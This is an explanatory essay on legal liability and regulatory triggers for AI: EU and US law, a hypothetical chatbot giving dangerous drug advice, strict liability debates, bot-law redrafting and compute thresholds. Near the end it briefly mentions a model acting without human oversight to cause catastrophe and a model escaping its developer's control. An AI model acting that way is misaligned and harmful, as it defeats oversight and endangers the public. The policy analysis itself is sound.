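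In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Critics had argued that the AI Act and the EU's new product liability law made the directive unnecessary. Axel Voss, who was responsible for the directive in the European Parliament, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty.

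That product liability law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The version published in 2024 used "after 9 December", and many summaries still do. Because the old law stops covering new products on 9 December, neither law would have covered a product launched that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed the gap by correcting the date. Earlier products stay under the old law unless a later update or other change substantially modifies them (Product Law Perspective, 2026). A chatbot launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new law when its provider replaces the underlying model.

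The directive treats software as a product, whether or not it contains AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) lists duties to disclose evidence and presumptions of defect among the directive's changes. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant must then disprove it.

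The general law therefore contains much of what the withdrawn proposal offered, without requiring anyone to prove that an AI was involved. But it covers fewer kinds of harm than the proposal, which applied to any damage that national law recognised. Under the general law, people can claim for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss, so a European in Moffatt's or Mobley's position couldn't use it. Voss therefore had good reason to say that something remained unsettled.

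### Two American answers to "the AI did it"

California's AB 316 became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*. This is a status rule, but it treats AI more like human staff. A delivery company can no more escape liability by saying that its software chose to speed than by saying that its driver did. Nobody has to detect an AI to apply the rule, because a defendant who tries this defence has already said that an AI was responsible.

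The law's main weakness is that defendants can still dispute causation, blame others, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) notes that machine learning systems can behave in ways that their developers and users can't foresee. A company can therefore argue that nobody could have predicted what its AI did, which is close to the forbidden defence. But it must support that argument with evidence of what it knew, such as test results and earlier complaints.

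The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) went much further. The bill would have made developers liable, however careful they had been, when an AI did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". A tort is a civil wrong that a victim can sue over. Developers would not have been liable if the user, or a company that had modified the system, intended the conduct or negligently caused it. The bill didn't cover defamation.

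Some torts depend on a mental state. To commit fraud, for example, someone must intend to deceive. The bill would have required courts to presume that an AI had that intention if a person who acted the same way would have had it. The developer could have tried to rebut this, but not by arguing that an AI can't have mental states. TechNet (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, called this an unworkable legal fiction in its letter to the committee. But courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds of their own either.

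An earlier version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and versions derived from them, and compensated only people who weren't using the model. The 2026 bill dropped both limits. Under both versions, a developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its model had met the standard of care for humans who do the same job, but the 2026 bill made this an "absolute defense" to all liability, including under existing law.

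That change could leave some victims worse off than they would be without the bill. Suppose a developer knows how to prevent a common error for $10,000 but doesn't do so. Under existing law, a victim could sue it for negligence or a defective design. Under the 2026 bill, the developer would owe nothing if its model was as careful as a competent human. The defence also refers to a "covered model", a term the 2025 version defined but the new bill doesn't. A committee held the bill for further study in March, and it failed in the 2026 session (Alexander Castro, 2026, *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI*).

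### A chatbot recommends the wrong painkiller

Joan takes warfarin to prevent blood clots. She tells the chatbot in a health app this and asks what to take for a sore back. It recommends ibuprofen and doesn't warn her that the combination can cause serious bleeding. She follows the advice and spends a week in hospital with a bleeding stomach. One company runs the app, and another developed the model behind it. A pharmacist who knew about the warfarin and gave the same answer would almost certainly be negligent.

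To win a negligence claim, Joan has to show that one of the companies was careless. Suppose the app company had pharmacists check 5,000 answers about drug interactions before launch. They found five dangerous ones, and the company corrected the cause of each. A court might well call that reasonable care, and Joan would lose, even though no careful pharmacist would have given her that answer. If another customer had reported the same mistake in March and the company had done nothing, she would probably win.

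Under the new EU directive, the company's testing matters much less. People are entitled to expect that a health app won't recommend a dangerous combination of common drugs, so the answer is strong evidence of a defect. The company's best argument is that, under the directive's recitals, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had printed a column advising readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who left it on for about three hours had a toxic reaction.

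The app company would compare its chatbot to that column. Joan could answer that a newspaper only carries advice someone has written, whereas the app's software produces the advice, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction. Her argument seems stronger under the directive, since treating every answer as mere information would exclude many of the injuries that chatbots are likely to cause. But the Court of Justice hasn't ruled on this under the new law. American courts face a similar question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a companion chatbot proceed if they concerned defects in the app, but not the ideas it expressed.

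Rhode Island's test starts with what a person would have done. Because a human adviser who gave Joan that answer would have been negligent, the developer must pay, however well it tested the model. But if the model left out the warning because the app company had told it to keep every answer under 20 words, the developer could blame the app company's negligence, so Joan would need to sue both.

The developer could also argue that its model gives one dangerous answer in 10,000 while pharmacists give five. The bill doesn't specify whether a court should judge the model by its overall record or by the answer that caused the harm. In negligence cases, courts normally judge the particular act, so a pharmacist with a perfect record is still liable for a first careless mistake. If courts did the same for AI, the developer's argument would fail.

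| Route | What Joan must show | Does careful testing defeat the claim? | Who pays if she wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A company was careless | Often | The careless company |
| EU product liability | The software was defective and injured her | Rarely | The app company, and the developer if its model was defective |
| Rhode Island's 2026 bill | A person who gave that answer would have been negligent | No | The developer, unless the app company's negligence led to the answer |

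### Should the same mistake cost the same?

Rhode Island's test has much in common with the principle, defended by the legal scholar Ryan Abbott in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour. If a company pays for every injury its software causes but only for those its staff cause carelessly, it has a reason to keep using people even when the software is safer. In an earlier article, *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Abbott proposed that suppliers who can show that a machine is safer than a reasonable person should be liable only for negligence. The court would judge what the machine did rather than its design.

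Suppose a company's human advisers injure ten people in every 100,000 consultations, three of them through carelessness, and each injury costs $100,000. The company pays only for the three careless injuries, or $300,000. An AI would injure only four people, but under strict liability the company would pay for all four, or $400,000. Under Abbott's rule, it would pay only for the injuries a careful person would have avoided. If two of the four were avoidable in that sense, the company would pay $200,000 and have a reason to choose the AI, the safer adviser.

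A serious objection is that AI and people make mistakes in different ways. A pharmacist who misremembers a drug interaction endangers the customers of one pharmacy, while a popular model may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Abbott's rule partly deals with this, because a company whose AI injures 1,000 people has to compensate all of them, but that helps only if the company has enough money.

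Judging an AI by the human standard also gives its developer little reason to make it safer than that standard requires, even when doing so is cheap. Abbott proposes raising the standard as machines improve. Once machines are clearly safer and practical to use, courts would judge people by what a machine would have done. A doctor who ignored a reliable diagnostic system might then be found negligent for a mistake that courts would excuse today.

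In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI systems, unlike people, lack intentions, so the law should judge them by objective standards, such as whether a reasonable person would have acted that way. In their view, the people and companies that design and use the systems should bear the responsibility, and a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with an AI. Moffatt's case and the disparate-impact claims against Workday fit this approach because none of them depends on what the software intended.

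This approach is harder to apply where the law protects people by requiring proof of intent. In the United States, a newspaper that prints a false claim about a senator is liable only if it knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it. If an AI had to meet an objective standard, liability for the same sentence could depend on whether a reporter or an AI wrote it. If they wrote the article together, a court would have to work out which of them contributed the false claim.

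A court can avoid much of this by asking what the claim's publishers knew and how carefully the developer tried to prevent false statements. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the host of embezzlement. The Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them. The standard for AI speech then depends on human conduct, as Ayres and Balkin recommend, but the host received no compensation.

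### The case for strict liability

Strict liability would compensate Joan even if both companies had taken every reasonable precaution. She also wouldn't have to argue about which precautions are reasonable for a technology that changes every few months. On the standard economic view, strict liability encourages investment in safety, because a company that pays for all the harm it causes saves money whenever a $1 million precaution prevents $2 million of injuries. TechNet argues the opposite, that paying regardless of care "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) showed that strict liability also makes a company consider how much of a risky activity to carry out, whereas under negligence it can expand the activity without paying for the added harm, as long as it takes reasonable care.

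In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability because an AI could cause more harm than any company could pay for. Suppose an AI has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most what it owns, so its expected liability is only $10 million. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Weil would let courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal such a risk, so that the developer pays before a catastrophe. Courts would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and juries could be very wrong. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, which would leave that estimate to insurers, but they have no past catastrophes to learn from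 either.

The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) raised a more practical objection, that a model's original developer has little knowledge of or control over how others use it. A developer that sells access can monitor use, raise its prices or require customers to share the cost of claims. Someone who publishes a model for free can't do any of this after others have downloaded it, so strict liability may make it too risky for them to publish at all. Whether that is a good result depends on how dangerous the model is. The 2025 bill tried to account for this with a cost threshold, which is a rough measure of danger.

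Abbott objects that strict liability for AI alone favours human services even when they are more dangerous. This is correct in principle but may matter little in practice. In the example above, the AI costs the company $100,000 more in liability than its staff do, or $1 per consultation. If using AI saves more than $1 per consultation, the company will switch anyway. The objection is strongest where injuries are common and expensive, as in surgery, because the extra liability could exceed the savings.

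### When the records have to show who acted

Humanlike AI undermines liability rules much less than it undermines CAPTCHAs or a forum's ban on bots. A customer harmed by a company's advice can sue the company whether the advice came from software or an employee, so she doesn't need to know which she was chatting with. A court can later examine the company's records, which don't become less reliable when the chatbot sounds more human.

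Now suppose a clinic runs the service and a nurse approves every answer the AI drafts. If she carelessly approved the advice about ibuprofen, she was negligent, and vicarious liability makes the clinic pay. If the clinic gave her so many drafts that nobody could have read them properly, the clinic itself was negligent. Joan may be able to win without proving how much of the answer the nurse wrote.

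The clinic and the developer will still argue about who should bear the cost. They need to know what the AI drafted, what the nurse changed and how long she spent on it. Under Rhode Island's bill, this evidence could also decide whether Joan has a claim against the developer, because the nurse's negligence might excuse the developer. Under the EU directive, the nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes Joan. If the model was defective and caused the injury, Joan can claim the full amount from the developer, which would then have to seek a share from the clinic.

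A court can draw conclusions against a company that hides its logs, but some companies may have no logs to disclose because they never kept any.

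## Whether functional definitions would serve safety better

If nobody recorded who acted, a court can't apply a rule that depends on whether an AI did it, but it may still be able to apply a rule that depends on what happened. In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) argue that laws should regulate behaviour wherever possible ("regulate verbs, not nouns").

Casey and Lemley begin their argument by noting that nobody, experts included, has produced a decent definition of robots or AI. They suspect that no right definition exists, because the technology takes many forms and keeps changing. Even a careful definition can soon become too broad, too narrow or irrelevant.

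*How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (Kominers, 2019) describes some of the results. The 1980s anti-hacking law that Amazon later used against Perplexity protected "federal interest computers", a term that technically covers many refrigerators. Some states required every car to have a driver, so companies testing self-driving cars had to put a person in the driver's seat. Casey and Lemley add that California's bot law is so broad that a smartphone might make its owner a bot. That seems exaggerated for the law as passed, since someone who dictates posts to a phone is still the source of those posts.

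Recent bills have a similar problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) examines the Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025, a proposal in the U.S. Congress about security risks from foreign-made robots. The bill would cover any robot that "resembles a human silhouette", and a court would have to decide whether that includes a robot with two arms and wheels. A second bill covers certain robots that move on "2 or 4 articulated limbs", which excludes robots with wheels or six legs. Yet a robot on wheels can leak data as easily as one that walks. The foundation proposes more detailed definitions. Casey and Lemley's approach would suggest a rule about what data a machine may send abroad, which would also apply to doorbell cameras.

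When a law has to single out robots, Casey and Lemley want courts to identify them case by case, an approach they call Turing's Razor. They offer six functional criteria for these "I know it when I see it" decisions, and think courts are generally better than legislators at applying such standards. Unlike a legislator, a judge can look at one particular account or machine without having to anticipate all the others. If a law must contain a fixed definition, they want a regulator to write it and to treat it as temporary.

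The advice on conduct is more persuasive than the advice on case-by-case identification. A judge can identify a bot only if someone brings a case, and no one seems to have brought one in the seven years of California's bot law. A shop deciding whether its chatbot needs a notice next week can't wait for a judgment.

### Technology-neutral law

Lawyers had a similar debate about the internet. A *technology-neutral* law applies regardless of the technology someone uses. American copyright law, for example, covers copying "by any method now known or later developed". Koops concluded in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) that laws should be abstract enough to last but concrete enough for people to know what is legal. He suggested mixing abstract and concrete rules and reviewing them periodically. Reed pointed out in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007) that people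 who call for neutrality mean different things by it, and asked whether it achieves what legislators want.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the AI Act's definition of an AI system as functional and technology-neutral because it doesn't depend on how developers build the system. The Act can therefore cover an agent with a completely new design. But the definition is neutral only between kinds of software, not between substrates. A person who does the same thing falls outside the Act, so it is still a status rule.

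*Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) illustrates a drawback of neutral rules with a park that could ban AK-47s, guns, weapons, or anything that might hurt others. A broader ban is harder to evade, but it also makes it harder for a man with a heavy walking stick to know whether he may come in. Functional rules don't have to be vague, though. A ban on noise above 50 decibels at night applies to both leaf blowers and trumpets, and an officer can enforce it with a meter. A forum's limit on posts per hour is just as precise.

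The legal scholar Paul Ohm defends laws that name a technology. According to Crootof and Ard, he thinks it is an advantage that these laws become irrelevant when a new technology arrives, because lawmakers then have to think again. But new technology doesn't always have this effect. The words "artificial voice" in the 1991 robocall law turned out to fit a technology Congress hadn't imagined. New York law still required public passenger lifts to have a seat for the operator long after most lifts had stopped needing an operator.

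A rule that describes conduct can still assume that a human is doing it. Crootof and Ard cite laws that require trucks to stop regularly so that the driver can sleep. A self-driving truck doesn't get tired, so the stop only delays the delivery. Anyone who redrafts a rule in functional terms has to ask which human limits the old rule was based on.

### What is different about AI

The case for AI-specific rules rests on several ways in which AI differs from people. Legislators could regulate some of these differences directly.

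| Reason to single out AI | What a rule could name instead | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copies cost almost nothing | The number of accounts, calls or purchases one person controls | A single harmful copy |
| It acts very fast | Requests or orders per minute | Slow, patient systems |
| One error can reach millions of people | The number of people subject to the same procedure | Rare but severe errors |
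| Punishment doesn't deter it | Whether someone who can pay is responsible | Systems that nobody controls |
| Its maker can test it before release | Whether it is a product | Which products need which tests |
| People want to know whether they are dealing with a person | Nothing equivalent | The whole interest |

The difficulty of deterring AI is less distinctive than it seems. Crootof and Ard observe that autonomous weapons can act independently but, unlike soldiers, can't be deterred by the threat of punishment, and that the same is true of child soldiers and animals. Lemley and Casey (2019) warn that ordering a robot to stop doing something will often be difficult, and that its owner may have done nothing wrong. In ordinary commerce, a court can still fine the operator, who can then change or switch off the AI. This fails if the operator has no money, can't be found or has lost control.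 Compulsory insurance would deal with the lack of money but wouldn't bring a system back under control, and it could apply equally to a shell company with human staff.

Testing before release is a better reason for AI-specific law. Testing one copy of a model provides information about every copy, whereas a driving test covers only one driver. If a $1 million test covers a model with 10 million users, it costs ten cents per user. The developer can also simultaneously correct all the copies it runs. Medicines law works similarly, but regulators still have to specify which tests a medicine needs, and they would have to do the same for AI.

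*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fake intimate images of real people. A functional law can punish anyone who makes or spreads them. A law that names image generators can also require filters to stop the software from producing them. Prevention helps because the harm happens quickly and the images are hard to remove, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people have found ways around such filters.

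People's interest in knowing whether they are dealing with a person is the hardest to express in functional terms. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended it in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay in The Atlantic. Because people readily treat anything that converses sensibly as a person with beliefs and wishes, Dennett feared that convincing fakes would destroy trust. He compared them to counterfeit money and wanted severe penalties for making them or passing them on. In *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale also proposes that AI should not counterfeit humanity. Another of his rules would require AI systems to always identify their makers, controllers and owners.

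Part of Dennett's concern doesn't depend on AI. A woman who has spent months writing to "Daniel, 34" is deceived whether a chatbot or a rotating team of paid writers answers her, and a rule against inventing a romantic partner would cover both. But even if the account makes no false claims about its life and only lets her assume she is writing to a person, she may still care that she isn't. Labeling an AI's arguments as AI-written seems to make them only slightly less persuasive, so her interest in knowing can't rest mainly on protection from persuasion. It is closer to wanting a human priest or a human chess opponent.

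Like counterfeit money, AI that passes as human can also harm people who never encounter it. The call-centre workers whose customers accuse them of being AI are already harmed in this way. A disclosure duty can reduce that suspicion only if most operators obey it, because otherwise customers can't assume that an unlabelled voice is human.

### Rewriting a bot law

To see what functional wording would change, suppose California kept its bot law's focus on sales and elections but replaced the definition of a bot and the intent requirement with this rule:

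> Anyone who controls more than three accounts presented as separate people must state on each account that the same controller runs them all. Accounts under common direction count together, no matter who owns them or writes the posts.

| Who is posting | The 2019 law | The redraft |
|---|---|---|
| A supplement company's program, with 300 accounts | Covered, if a prosecutor proves intent | Covered |
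| An employee who approves AI drafts for 300 accounts | Probably not covered | Covered |
| A hundred paid writers using false names | Not covered | Covered |
| A novelist who promotes books under five pen names | Not covered | Covered |
| One AI account that poses as a cured patient to sell pills | Covered, if a prosecutor proves intent | Not covered |
| 500 volunteers who post a campaign's text from their own accounts | Not covered | Depends on who controls the accounts |

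The company can no longer avoid the law by paying someone to approve posts or write them. The law also unintentionally restricts the novelist. She may have kept her names separate so that readers of her children's books don't find her thrillers, and the legislature might want an exception for her. Raising the limit to ten accounts would also protect her, but it would let everyone else run ten accounts.

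The redraft doesn't cover the single AI patient, though false advertising law still covers the lie. It also doesn't cover a shop's chatbot called Megan that talks to 10,000 customers through one account, because it doesn't count conversations. A legislature that wanted customers to know Megan is an AI would have to keep a disclosure duty for AI alongside the new rule.

A prosecutor would have to prove that the accounts had a common controller and were presented as separate people. Passwords, payment cards, shared devices and instructions to staff could show common control, much as they do in the ticket cases. The posts could show that the accounts were presented as separate people. The prosecutor wouldn't have to prove who or what wrote the posts.

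The nurse who criticises her hospital anonymously from one account can't break this rule, however she posts. If someone accuses her of running five accounts, the platform can check whether they share a device or a login without revealing her name. It can still make mistakes, because people in the same family or public library may share an internet connection.

The dispute will be over whether accounts are under common direction. The Zurich researchers used 33 accounts on r/changemyview. Without the redraft's second sentence, 11 people with three accounts each could have run the same experiment without disclosing anything. That sentence would let an investigator use their shared software and instructions to show common direction. Volunteers' accounts are harder to classify. A campaign that emails volunteers a suggested text doesn't control their accounts, while one that holds their passwords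 does. If a campaign pays each volunteer $5 to post wording it has approved, a court could reasonably decide either way.

The redraft therefore depends on who decides what an account posts, rather than on how much a human wrote. Payments and passwords often provide evidence of who decides, whereas there is usually no evidence of what a person thought while approving a draft.

### Two laws on automated decisions

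Functional wording can also leave loopholes. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law combines both kinds of trigger, since it covers tools based on machine learning and similar techniques, but only if they "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

The city's rules interpret that phrase narrowly. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose an employer bases 34% of each applicant's mark on an interview, 33% on a work sample and 33% on the software's score. The law wouldn't apply, even though the software could decide many close cases.

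For *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that considers its tool exempt doesn't have to publish anything, including its reasons.

A later audit suggests the city wasn't finding violations either. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

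The EU's Court of Justice interpreted a stricter phrase more broadly. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a qualified right not to face important decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Schufa, a German credit agency, calculated scores for how likely people were to repay loans, and banks used them. Schufa argued that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, an applicant could lose the protection just because one company calculated the score and another refused the loan.

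Under this test, a bank can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign the refusal. Suppose it refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. This suggests that the score determines the outcome, although employees might have refused the same applicants based on their other records. A regulator could ask the employees to assess a comparable group without seeing the scores. If they refused only 700 of 1,000, the score would account for about 280 refusals. The regulator could measure this without asking how carefully anyone had thought about each file.

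Who applies the test probably explains the difference in outcomes as much as the wording does. In New York, employers decide privately whether their own tools count, and applicants may never learn that a tool exists. In the Schufa case, an applicant who knew about her score went to court. New York could close the loophole by requiring every large employer to publish how many applicants from each group pass each stage of hiring. Employers could then no longer avoid the law by changing how much weight they give a score, but those that use no software would also have to collect and publish the data.

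### Laws triggered by training compute

Some of the most important AI safety laws apply regardless of what the AI says or does. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature later brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

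Before training begins, a developer can estimate how much computing it will take. For a typical language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) multiplied by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵, which is below it.

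Rules based on how much computing a developer bought are status rules, since they can't apply to a person, however dangerous that person's skills. But they avoid nearly all the problems of bot laws and CAPTCHAs. A developer knows how much it bought, and a regulator can check the records. The amount doesn't change when a model learns to hesitate and use slang, or when a person edits its output.

A compute threshold measures danger only indirectly. Wang and colleagues warn that thresholds can miss systems that cause harm with little computing, such as misinformation bots, and can catch harmless systems that need a lot. Better training methods make the first problem worse. If a developer learns to build the same 1.2 × 10²⁶-operation model with a third of the computing, the new version takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations and falls outside the law.

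Companies can also change their technology to avoid a rule. Wang and colleagues describe EU rules aimed at crops altered by recombinant DNA technology, which combines genetic material in a laboratory. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which change plants' genes at random and may be just as risky.

For these reasons, Wang and colleagues would normally regulate how people use AI and what results from it. They accept technical triggers only when a technology-neutral rule is impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its costs. Their main example is catastrophic misuse of a powerful model, because punishing someone after a pandemic comes too late.

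A functional trigger for that danger might cover any model that can give expert help with a biological weapon to a novice. This is closer to the harm the law is meant to prevent, but a developer has to test the model to learn whether the rule applies. Wang and colleagues point out that such tests are unreliable for general-purpose models, whose behaviour can change with further training or different instructions. Compute works better as a first screen to identify the developers that must run tests. The results can then determine which precautions they need.

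SB 53 selects developers by computing power but uses a functional test to define some of the dangers they must assess. These include a model that, without meaningful human oversight, contributes to a catastrophe by doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Legislators can use other triggers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts definitions of general-purpose AI by whether they rely on a written description, a numerical threshold, the system's use, an authority's designation or the type of output. The EU combines a threshold with designation. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models below that level.

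*Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation* concludes that the AI Act's specific provisions on general-purpose models made the Act more likely to stay relevant. The think tank CERRE (2025) argues that some of the Act's other choices could lock in particular technologies and business arrangements, because the Act assumes a simpler chain of companies than actually exists. Lock-in is less of a problem for a numerical threshold, which lawmakers can change without redesigning everyone's duties. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

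### Which trigger fits which harm

| Harm | Most suitable trigger | Who needs to know what |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Deception that causes a loss | The victim needs evidence of the lie and the loss |
| Mass manipulation | Many accounts under common control | The platform must link the accounts |
| Accidents | Injury from a defective product or careless service | A court needs records from the companies involved |
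| Dangerous capabilities | Training compute, followed by tests | The developer must know its computing use and test results |
| Passing an AI off as a person | AI status | The operator must know that it runs an AI |

Fraud law needs the least change because it already covers lies no matter who tells them. AI makes fraud cheaper to attempt, but a bank can delay unusual transfers without knowing whether a person or a cloned voice persuaded the customer. A special offence of AI fraud would also require prosecutors to prove that AI was used.

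A rule triggered by fake accounts would miss some mass manipulation. A companion app can try to change the political views of a million users through private conversations that are openly labelled as AI, without using any fake accounts. A legislature could require any service above a certain size to disclose when someone pays it to promote a view. That rule would apply equally to a company that employed people to hold the conversations.

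The general product liability and negligence rules are a good starting point for accidents. Abbott's objection to charging more for a machine's mistake than for a person's also supports applying the same rules to both. That objection is weaker for a model whose failure could cost more than its developer owns.

Dangerous capabilities are the clearest case for a status rule. A functional rule usually applies only after someone has done something, but a developer may have a dangerous model that nobody has yet misused. A functional rule has the same problem with a model that might escape its developer's control, because once the model has acted, people may no longer be able to stop it.
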